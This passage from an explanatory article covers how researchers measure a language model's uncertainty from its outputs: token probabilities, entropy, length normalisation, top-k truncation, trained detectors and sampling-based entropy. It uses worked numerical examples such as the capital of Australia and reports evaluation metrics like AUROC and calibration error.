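# Measuring a Language Model's Uncertainty from Its Output: Token Probabilities, Entropy, MARS and SelfCheckGPT

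## What do a language model's token probabilities tell us?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and these probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. Chat programs normally show only the text, but researchers in uncertainty quantification try to turn the probabilities into a score that is high when an answer is likely to be wrong. Such a score would be useful because language models hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, and readers can rarely detect this from the wording alone. Most of the evidence on these scores comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) answering factual questions, and it may not apply to larger models or other tasks.

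### From logits to an answer

The network's last layer produces a raw number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Temperature 2 flattens the distribution to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, while temperature 0.5 sharpens it, giving the first token 0.98. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it changes their probabilities a good deal, so a token probability is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

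Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats the lost level as a separate signal. If every logit is low but one is well above the rest, softmax still gives that token a high probability. In the paper's example, a model repeats the medicine name "Glucomannan" because it appears earlier in the text. The context makes the next word obvious, even though the model may have little knowledge of the medicine.

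A decoding rule then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons. Under greedy decoding the model always gave the correct answer, John Astin. Under sampling it sometimes answered Ted Cassidy. The network was the same in both cases, and the random draw accounts for the error. (Programs treat "temperature 0" as an instruction to decode without randomness, since the formula itself would divide by zero.)

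Whichever rule is in use, the program appends the chosen token to the text and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, by the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give an answer probability of 0.68. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12, although none of them looks doubtful alone, and so most scoring formulas correct for length.

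Uncertainty over whole answers has to be estimated from a few of them, because there are too many possible answers to list them all and add up their probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Their translation models had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>46</sup> different ten-token outputs.

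### The hypothesis, and the gap in it

Methods that use these probabilities rest on the hypothesis that when a model lacks knowledge, its distribution is flat. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains this with two unfinished sentences. The footballer Lionel Messi probably appears many times in the training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the token "footballer" should get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a" the model has no definite information to use, so the probability spreads over many occupations, and whichever one the decoding rule picks is likely to be false.

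A flat distribution doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge. The John Smith prompt doesn't identify which of the many John Smiths it means, so even a model that knew about all of them should produce a flat distribution. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* gives the example of a request for the name of an American president, where "Barack" and "George" are both good ways to begin. The distribution can also be flat at a comma that many other words could replace.

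The distribution is over which text comes next, but a user wants to know which statement is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that when a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even if the claim itself is not in doubt. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the probability is divided between them. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases. This is sometimes feasible for a short answer, but a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases, and there is no clear boundary on what counts as one.

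Their experiments used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. On multiplication and division questions with a single right answer, the probability of GPT-3's answer differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the average difference was 33.7 points. The probabilities on these questions were far too low, as one would expect if correct answers take probability from each other. Probabilities can also be too high, since a model can put nearly all its probability on a false statement.

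### Uncertainty about what?

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of the whole distribution of possible outputs, from confidence, which is a property of one particular output. Many authors use the two words as opposites, but it helps to keep them separate. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 might all go to one other answer or be split evenly among forty. Confidence in the chosen answer is 0.6 in both cases, but entropy, the standard measure of spread, is 0.67 in the first case and 2.15 in the second.

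Malinin and Gales found that a token's probability was slightly better than the entropy at its position for detecting wrong tokens in the output of speech recognition models. Their explanation is that entropy relates to the chance of some error at that position, while the token's probability relates to the chance that this particular token is wrong.

A second distinction concerns the cause. Epistemic uncertainty, or knowledge uncertainty, comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, is inherent in the question. In theory one can separate them by training several copies of a model from different random starting points and comparing their outputs:

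$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{average entropy of the copies} + \text{disagreement between the copies}$$

The first term on the right is data uncertainty, and the second, a mutual information, is knowledge uncertainty. Suppose there are two copies of the model and two possible answers. If each copy gives both answers a probability of 0.5, all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. If one copy is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the averaged distribution is still 0.5 and 0.5, but all the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty. We can't tell these cases apart from a single model's distribution.

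Malinin and Gales used ten copies of each translation model. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, and Huang and colleagues add that the training data is either secret or too big to search, so nobody can easily confirm that a given fact was missing from it. The boundary between inherent randomness and missing knowledge also depends on the set-up. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats a standard example in which two classes overlap on one measured feature, so an item's class looks inherently random until someone measures a second feature that separates them.

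Taparia and colleagues prefer to divide uncertainty by where it arises: an ambiguous prompt, a gap in knowledge, or randomness in decoding. For example, Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, but the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. The model may have lacked the fact, or "first" may have been unclear between first credited role and first appearance on screen. To measure knowledge gaps, they fine-tuned five versions of each of two models and checked whether the versions disagreed. On trivia questions, this disagreement predicted errors no better than chance.

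Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that there is no generally accepted definition of uncertainty for language models, so they use a working definition. An uncertainty method is any function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and a good method gives correct answers lower numbers than incorrect ones. This definition is testable, though it leaves open what uncertainty is.

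### What a method needs to see

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box access includes the network's internal states, which a researcher can use to train a classifier to spot errors. Grey-box access includes the token probabilities but not the internal states. Black-box access, which is all that many commercial services offer, includes only the text. A researcher with black-box access can run the text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but Manakul and colleagues found that other models' probabilities did noticeably worse than GPT-3's own on text from GPT-3.

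Two comparison methods ask the model whether its answer is correct. Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "90%", that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It needs only black-box access. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. Measuring P(True) usually requires grey-box access, because the researcher reads the probability of the token "True".

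### How researchers grade a score

Every test starts by judging whether each answer is correct, and these judgments are fairly crude. Bakman and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each answer with the reference answer. Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if a measure of its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3. A different rule would change some of these judgments, and therefore the results.

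Given the labels, the commonest metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Here are four invented answers with two invented scores, each of which claims to be the probability that the answer is wrong:

| Answer | Correct? | Score 1 | Score 2 |
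|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| B | no | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| C | yes | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| D | yes | 0.10 | 0.01 |

There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. On score 1, A is higher than both C and D, while B is higher than D but lower than C. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

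To compute AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, the user flags answers as wrong when their uncertainty score is above a threshold, and then varies the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level, the value that random flagging would get, is the share of wrong answers in the data, so raw values are easy to misread. Annotators working with Manakul and colleagues judged 1,908 sentences from GPT-3's encyclopedia-style passages and found 73% of them at least partly false. GPT-3's token probabilities detected the false sentences with an AUC-PR of 83.2%, only 10.2 points above the chance level of 73.0%. When the target was true sentences instead, the AUC-PR was 54.0%, against a chance level of 27.0%.

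The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to how someone might use a score. Malinin and Gales plot the remaining error rate as a human corrects more of the answers, starting with the most uncertain. PRR is the improvement over a random order, divided by the improvement from a perfect order that puts all the wrong answers first. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random. Score 1 gets 0.5. Bakman and colleagues instead plot accuracy among the answers that remain after rejection, which gives about 0.57 on the same four answers. PRR values from different papers are comparable only if the papers built the curve in the same way.

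AUROC, AUC-PR and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct. The usual metric, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Score 2 ranks the four answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated. It puts both wrong answers above both right ones, so its AUROC is 1. Expressed as confidence, however, its values are between 96% and 99% for every answer. With all four answers in one bin, the average confidence is 97.5% and the accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.475.

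A score can also be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. A score that assigns 50% to all four answers has an ECE of zero but can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation.

Real scores can also rank answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated. One of the sampling-based scores that Taparia and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had a respectable AUROC of 0.731 on trivia questions but an ECE of 0.364. A user with enough labelled answers can often fix poor calibration by mapping the scores onto observed accuracy, which doesn't change their order. But most studies don't check whether scores need this correction. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against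 correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking metrics.

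## How is a single answer scored from its token probabilities?

The scores that require the least computation need only one answer. The model computes a probability for every token as it writes the answer, so scoring takes only a little more arithmetic. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies "The capital is Canberra". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

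| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| capital | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The first three words are easy to predict, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the name of the city. If the model had replied with only "Canberra", also with probability 0.40, its uncertainty about the fact would have been the same, so ideally the two replies would get the same score.

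### Adding up the log-probabilities

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the four probabilities, 0.369. Programs usually work with its logarithm, the sequence log-probability, because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Reversing the sign makes the summed score higher for less probable answers. The score is 0.998 for the sentence and 0.916 for the single word, so it does fairly well on this example.

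The sum does worse when answers differ more in length. A probability is at most 1, so its negative logarithm is at least 0, and each extra token raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. If the $L$ tokens of an answer contribute $c$ on average, the sum is $cL$, which grows in proportion to length. Twenty tokens with probability 0.95 each give a sum of 1.03, which is more than the 0.916 for "Canberra" alone, even though none of the twenty is doubtful.

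Some of this growth is reasonable, since a long answer has more places for errors. In the maths experiments of *TokUR* (2025), dividing the log-probability by length made it worse at detecting faulty solutions, and length alone was a competitive predictor of errors.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the summed score has a better theoretical basis than its length-normalised versions. They start from scoring rules, which are functions that grade a probability forecast against the outcome. The usual logarithmic rule leads to the entropy over all possible answers, which takes many samples to estimate. They use the zero-one rule instead, which checks only whether the outcome was the one the forecast rated most likely. For a single model, this rule gives an uncertainty of

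$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

where $y^*$ is the model's most probable answer. This is the chance that a randomly sampled answer would differ from $y^*$. It ranks questions in the same order as $-\log p(y^* \mid x)$, the summed score of that answer. Dividing by length can change the order, and Aichberger and colleagues call it a heuristic.

Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sequences, so they use the greedy answer as an approximation. It can miss. Suppose that one opening token has a probability of 0.6 but leads to two equally likely endings, while another has 0.4 and only one possible ending. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and produces an answer with a probability of 0.30, although the other answer has 0.40. (Papers use different names for these scores. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists the score of the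 most probable answer as "maximum sequence probability" and that of the greedy answer as "G-NLL".)

The argument is sound for exact strings, but different wordings of the same fact split the probability, so a model can look uncertain even when nearly all its probability is on answers that name the same city.

Models also mark the end of an answer with a special token, which has a probability like any other. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, point out that papers often don't say whether they include this token. In their example, a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica is. Its answer begins with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or continues with "city" with probability 0.4. The probability of the complete answer "vatican" is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because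 the 0.8 also covers "vatican city". Likewise, 0.369 is the probability that the reply begins with "The capital is Canberra", whatever follows.

### Averaging over the tokens

The standard correction for length is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. This gives the average negative log-probability:

$$\text{average} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Two other common scores put this average on a different scale. Perplexity is $e^{\text{average}}$, and the length-normalised score is $e^{-\text{average}}$, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "The capital is Canberra" has an average of 0.249, a perplexity of 1.28 and a length-normalised score of 0.779. All three rank answers by uncertainty in the same order, so comparing perplexity with average log-probability can't show that one ranks answers better than the other.

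Later papers usually credit the length-normalised score to Malinin and Gales, who gave the formal treatment of uncertainty over sequences. They start from the entropy over whole sequences, which can be higher for long sequences than for short ones. To compare sequences of different lengths, they divide each uncertainty measure by length to get the uncertainty per token.

Averaging has a drawback of its own. Suppose an answer has one doubtful token with a negative log-probability of $d$, and the other $L-1$ tokens have an average of $e$. Then

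$$\text{average} = \frac{d + (L-1)e}{L} = e + \frac{d-e}{L}$$

The doubtful token raises the average by $(d-e)/L$, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. In the Canberra sentence, $d$ is 0.916 and $e$ is 0.027. The table adds a twenty-word answer with nineteen equally easy words and the same doubtful "Canberra":

| Score | "Canberra" | "The capital is Canberra" | Twenty-word answer |
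|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.400 | 0.369 | 0.239 |
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.916 | 0.998 | 1.433 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.916 | 0.249 | 0.072 |
| Perplexity | 2.50 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Length-normalised score | 0.400 | 0.779 | 0.931 |
| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The model is equally unsure of the city in all three columns. As the answer gets longer, the sum makes the model look less certain and the average makes it look more certain. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both trends in the output of Llama 3.1 8B, where the summed score rose with length while perplexity fell.

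A length-normalised score is also not a probability. In the Vatican example, if we leave out the end token, "vatican" has a normalised score of 0.8 and "vatican city" has √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.566. These add up to more than 1, so the Canberra sentence's score of 0.779 doesn't mean that it has a 78% chance of being true, or even that the model has a 78% chance of writing it.

### Taking the least probable token

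The maximum negative log-probability ignores every token except the least probable one:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_t \left(-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

The maximum is 0.916 for all three answers in the table, because adding high-probability words doesn't change it. But the least probable token isn't always the one that matters to whether the answer is correct. If the model wrote "The capital is, perhaps surprisingly, Canberra" and "perhaps" had a probability of 0.05, the maximum would be 3.0 and would reflect only the choice of wording.

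The maximum also depends on the answer's length. Suppose that 2% of harmless tokens have a probability below 0.40, independently of one another. A four-token answer has an 8% chance of containing at least one of them, while a fifty-token answer has a 64% chance.

Manakul and colleagues compared the maximum and the average on sentences generated by GPT-3. The maximum was better at finding sentences with any false content, with an AUC-PR of 87.5% against 83.2% for the average (chance is 73.0%). It was worse at finding true sentences (50.5% against 54.0%) and at finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented (35.9% against 38.9%). One plausible reason is that a sentence is false if any part of it is false, so a single improbable token can be enough to identify it, but that token is weaker evidence of how much of the sentence is wrong.

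Other methods emphasize tokens based on their role in the answer instead of using the least probable one. MARS weights each token by its importance to the answer, and first-token confidence uses only the first token of the answer itself.

### Measuring entropy at each position

The scores so far use only the probability of the token that the model chose. Token entropy uses the whole next-token distribution:

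$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital is" the model gives Canberra 0.40, Sydney 0.35, Melbourne 0.15 and one other token 0.10. The entropy is

$$0.40(0.916) + 0.35(1.050) + 0.15(1.897) + 0.10(2.303) = 1.249$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Each term is a token's probability times its negative log-probability. Entropy is therefore the average negative log-probability that one would get by drawing the token again and again.

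Entropy therefore doesn't depend on which token the model chose. If random sampling picks Sydney instead of Canberra, the entropy at that position is still 1.249, but the token's negative log-probability rises from 0.916 to 1.050, and the average for the whole sentence rises from 0.249 to 0.283. With Melbourne, the average would be 0.495. Entropy can indicate that this position is risky, but it gives the correct city and the wrong ones the same score. Log-probability gives them different scores, though Sydney's is close to Canberra's because the model assigns it almost as high a probability.

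To score a whole answer, one can take the mean or the maximum of the token entropies:

$$\text{mean entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t \qquad\qquad \text{maximum entropy} = \max_t H_t$$

Averaging the entropies dilutes the effect of one uncertain word, just as averaging the log-probabilities does. If the leftover probability at each of the first three words belongs to a single alternative, their entropies are 0.199, 0.098 and 0.056. The mean for the sentence is then 0.400, although the entropy at the city is 1.249. The maximum is 1.249, but as before, harmless but unpredictable words can also raise it.

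Malinin and Gales show that average log-probability and mean token entropy are closely related. Averaging either score over many sampled answers gives an estimate of the uncertainty over whole sequences. On a single answer, the two scores can differ considerably. Malinin and Gales tested both as ways to find bad translations and transcriptions, using probabilities combined from several copies of each model. For English-to-German translation, log-probability had a PRR of 0.458 and entropy had 0.281. For English-to-French, the values were 0.390 and 0.259. They were much closer on clean speech recordings, at 0.659 and 0.612.

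They attribute the difference to the number of acceptable outputs. A recording has one correct transcription, so if several words are plausible, the model is probably unsure what the speaker said. A sentence has many good translations, so entropy is often high only because other wordings would also be acceptable. The log-probability is less affected because it uses only the probabilities of the words the model wrote.

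Both kinds of score depend on the temperature. At temperature 0.1, the probability of Canberra in the example would rise from 0.40 to 0.79, and the entropy would fall from 1.249 to 0.512. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text. It grades answers generated at temperature 0.1, but it also measures uncertainty on a second answer, generated at temperature 1 only for that purpose. Rescaling the first answer's stored logits wouldn't give the same result, because a different token at any step changes every later distribution.

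### When only the top few probabilities are available

Commercial services that offer token probabilities usually return them only for the most probable tokens at each position, often up to 20. This limit has little effect on scores based on log-probability if the service always includes the chosen token, but calculating entropy requires the rest of the distribution.

Suppose that a service returns only the top two tokens in the Canberra example, 0.40 and 0.35. The true entropy is 1.249, and there are three simple ways to estimate it:

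- Leave out the missing tokens. The two visible terms add up to 0.734.
- Renormalise, meaning divide the visible probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. They become 0.533 and 0.467, and the entropy is 0.691.
- Treat the missing 0.25 as a single token. The entropy is 1.081.

The first two methods can be badly misleading when the distribution is flat. If the top two tokens had probabilities of 0.04 and 0.035, renormalising would again give 0.691, because the ratio between them is the same. Leaving out the missing tokens would give 0.246, making the model look more certain than in the original example when it is far less certain. Treating the remainder as one token gives a true lower bound on the entropy. The upper bound comes from spreading the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which for modern models contains well over 100,000 tokens, according to Aichberger and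 colleagues. With 100,000 tokens, the entropy in the original example could be anywhere from 1.08 to 3.96.

More tokens narrow the range. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much of the probability the top tokens hold in 12 language models. They also trained an error detector, a small neural network that reads the log-probabilities of an answer in order, and varied how many tokens it could use at each position. The detector's performance is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged here over the correct and incorrect classes:

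| Tokens returned per position | Share of probability, 12 models | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that 20 tokens are enough to approximate the full entropy closely. This is true at the upper end of the range, where the missing 0.3% of the probability can contribute at most about 0.05 nats. But a missing 5% can contribute up to 0.73 nats, more than half the entropy at "Canberra". These maximums assume that the missing probability is spread evenly over the remaining tokens, which is unlikely in practice, so the real error should be smaller. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the top 100 tokens and renormalises their probabilities, which should lose very little.

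The problem is more serious with very few tokens. GPT-3's interface returned the probabilities of only five, and Manakul and colleagues found that mean entropy computed from those five was worse at detecting false sentences than average log-probability, with an AUC-PR of 80.7% against 83.2%. They suspected that five tokens were too few. When they ran the same text through LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta that gave them the full distribution, entropy did better than log-probability, at 80.8% against 75.4%. This supports their suspicion only weakly, because LLaMA was scoring text that GPT-3 had written and may have given the chosen words low probabilities simply because it would have phrased things differently.

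### Using more of the information from one pass

Taking the mean or maximum of an answer's token probabilities discards their order. Shapiro and colleagues tested how much this matters by training several kinds of detector on log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector that used only summary statistics reached an F1 of 0.430, while those that used the token order reached between 0.551 and 0.670. The answers came from existing datasets rather than from Llama, so the result may differ for a model that scores its own output. The detectors also need labelled examples, and the F1 of one trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it was applied to those of Qwen 2.5 7B.

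Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a simpler addition, the Calibrated Entropy Score. It combines the mean and maximum token entropy after converting each to a percentile. First, one collects the token entropies from a set of reference answers, ideally correct ones. Let $F_0(h)$ be the share of these entropies that are no higher than $h$. The score of a new answer is then

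$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\text{mean entropy}) \times F_0(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

For the Canberra sentence, the mean is 0.400 and the maximum is 1.249. If 80% of the reference entropies were at or below 0.400 and 95% at or below 1.249, the score would be √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87. Converting a single score to a percentile wouldn't change the ranking of the answers, so any improvement in AUROC has to come from combining the mean and the maximum.

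The experiments covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Six models were open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged whether each answer was correct. In all 80 combinations, the token entropy distributions of correct and incorrect answers still differed by a statistically significant amount after the researchers removed the difference in means, so the distributions contain some information about correctness beyond the mean.

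It adds little to error detection, however. The table compares the score with perplexity on four of the datasets, using the version that builds its reference from all the answers and needs no labels:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: CES | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | GPT-4o-mini: CES | GPT-4o-mini: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.622 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
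| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.682 |

Over all eight datasets, the average gain in AUROC was about 0.005 for Llama 3 8B and 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini, while the uncertainty on each AUROC value was usually 0.02 or more. The score beat all the other one-pass methods in 43 of the 80 combinations. These figures come from the same answers that supplied the reference distribution. Villani and colleagues say the score is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens, and they tested it only on short answers with greedy decoding. The maximum also still depends on answer length. If token entropies were independent, the highest one in a correct answer would be, on average, at about the 83rd percentile for a five-token answer and the 95th for a twenty-token answer.

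Entropy also doesn't depend on which words the model is choosing between. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that is undecided between "big" and "small" and another that is undecided between "big" and "huge". If the probabilities are the same, every score described so far is the same for both models, although only the first is unsure of the facts.

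Their detector, GURI, therefore also receives the identities of the tokens. At each position, it takes the ten most probable tokens and the chosen one, and represents each by a fixed list of random numbers that identifies it. It combines these lists with the log-probabilities and feeds them to a small neural network, which learns from thousands of answers marked correct or incorrect to predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers tested GURI on three open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.721 for LOS-Net, a similar trained detector that receives only the probabilities. The best simple score, chosen separately for each model and dataset from the mean, minimum and maximum token probabilities, averaged 0.602.

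On GPT-4.1, the token identities raised the mean AUROC from 0.674 to 0.718, although AUROC on trivia questions fell slightly, from 0.725 to 0.718. For the open models, the identities of the tokens the model did not choose were enough for the whole gain.

It is less clear whether GURI has learned to distinguish synonyms from rival facts. With random labels, "big" is no more similar to "huge" than to "small", so the detector can learn such relationships only from its training examples. Replacing the random labels with ones that reflect meaning made GURI slightly worse in all nine tests. It might instead have learned which words tend to appear when a model is wrong, for instance because they belong to difficult topics. When applied to a model it was not trained on, GURI still beat LOS-Net in 17 of 18 cases. But when it was trained on questions with a supplied passage and tested on questions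 without one, or the reverse, its mean AUROC was 0.529, close to chance.

The researchers also took the unusual step of making the open models continue every answer to 100 tokens, even after the model had produced an end token. They counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The simple scores average or take the maximum over the whole answer, including the extra text, so they may have looked worse than they would in normal use.

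Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, keep to plain probabilities but look beyond the single answer. Their method, PRO, uses the top $K$ answers, so $K$ counts complete answers and not tokens at one position. A search procedure produces ten candidate answers for each question, and the method estimates the entropy over all possible answers from the most probable ones:

$$\text{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

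where $p_1$ is the probability of the most probable answer and $p_K$ that of the least probable one kept. The formula follows from a simple bound. Every answer left out has a probability of at most $p_K$, so its negative log-probability is at least $-\log p_K$. Using that minimum for all the missing answers gives a value that can't exceed the true entropy.

In the Canberra example with one-word answers, $K=1$ gives 0.916, the summed score of the top answer. $K=2$ adds Sydney and gives 0.996, $K=3$ adds Melbourne and gives 1.208, and all four answers give the exact entropy of 1.249. PRO sets $K$ separately for each question by keeping only the answers whose probability is above a threshold. This threshold was tuned on about 100 labelled questions for each combination of model and dataset, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

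The evaluation covered five open models with 2 to 40 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. PRO had the best or joint best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its average was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the summed score of the top answer alone. About two-thirds of that gain came from two combinations, both with Llama 2 13B, where PRO raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.802 and from 0.600 to 0.716. For the two Falcon models, it made almost no difference. The summed score also needs no labelled questions and no search for ten answers, so it may be the better choice when labelled data or compute is limited.

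The same experiments give some support to Aichberger and colleagues' argument against dividing by length. The average log-probability of the top answer had a mean AUROC of 0.646, compared with 0.715 for the sum, although the average did better in 3 of the 15 combinations.

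## What do several sampled answers add?

The scores in the previous section are mostly based on a single answer. Sampling ten answers to the same question shows whether the model gives the same fact each time. This takes about ten times as much computation, so it has to improve the uncertainty estimate enough to be worthwhile.

### Estimating the entropy over all answers

Most methods of this kind try to estimate sequence entropy, the uncertainty over whole answers:

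$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

This is the formula for token entropy with complete answers in place of tokens. A real model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute the sum exactly. But like token entropy, it equals the average negative log-probability over random draws, so a sample can estimate it. The Monte Carlo estimate draws $N$ answers and averages their negative log-probabilities:

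$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

Malinin and Gales divide each answer's log-probability by the answer's length before averaging. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret this as assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, dividing by length made a large difference on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are a few words long.

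With few samples the estimate is noisy. In the earlier example of one-word answers, Canberra has a probability of 0.40, Sydney 0.35, Melbourne 0.15 and one other city 0.10, so the true entropy is 1.249. If ten draws produce Canberra six times and Sydney four times, the estimate is 0.970. If they produce Canberra and Sydney three times each and the other two cities twice each, it is 1.430. Rare answers add to the noise, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, because their log-probabilities are large in magnitude. A single answer with a probability of one in a million contributes 1.38 to the mean of ten samples.

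Aichberger and colleagues measured the noise in entropy estimates on 2,000 artificial distributions, each small enough to sum exactly, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens. The estimates varied substantially even with multiple samples, but greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the probability of the most probable answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

More samples would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't solve the problem of paraphrase. Suppose that ten samples for the capital of Australia come out as follows:

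| Sampled answer | Times | City named |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It is Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 4 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

If we treat the shares as probabilities, the entropy over the four strings is

$$0.3(1.204) + 0.2(1.609) + 0.4(0.916) + 0.1(2.303) = 1.280$$

But "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are the same answer. Counting them together gives

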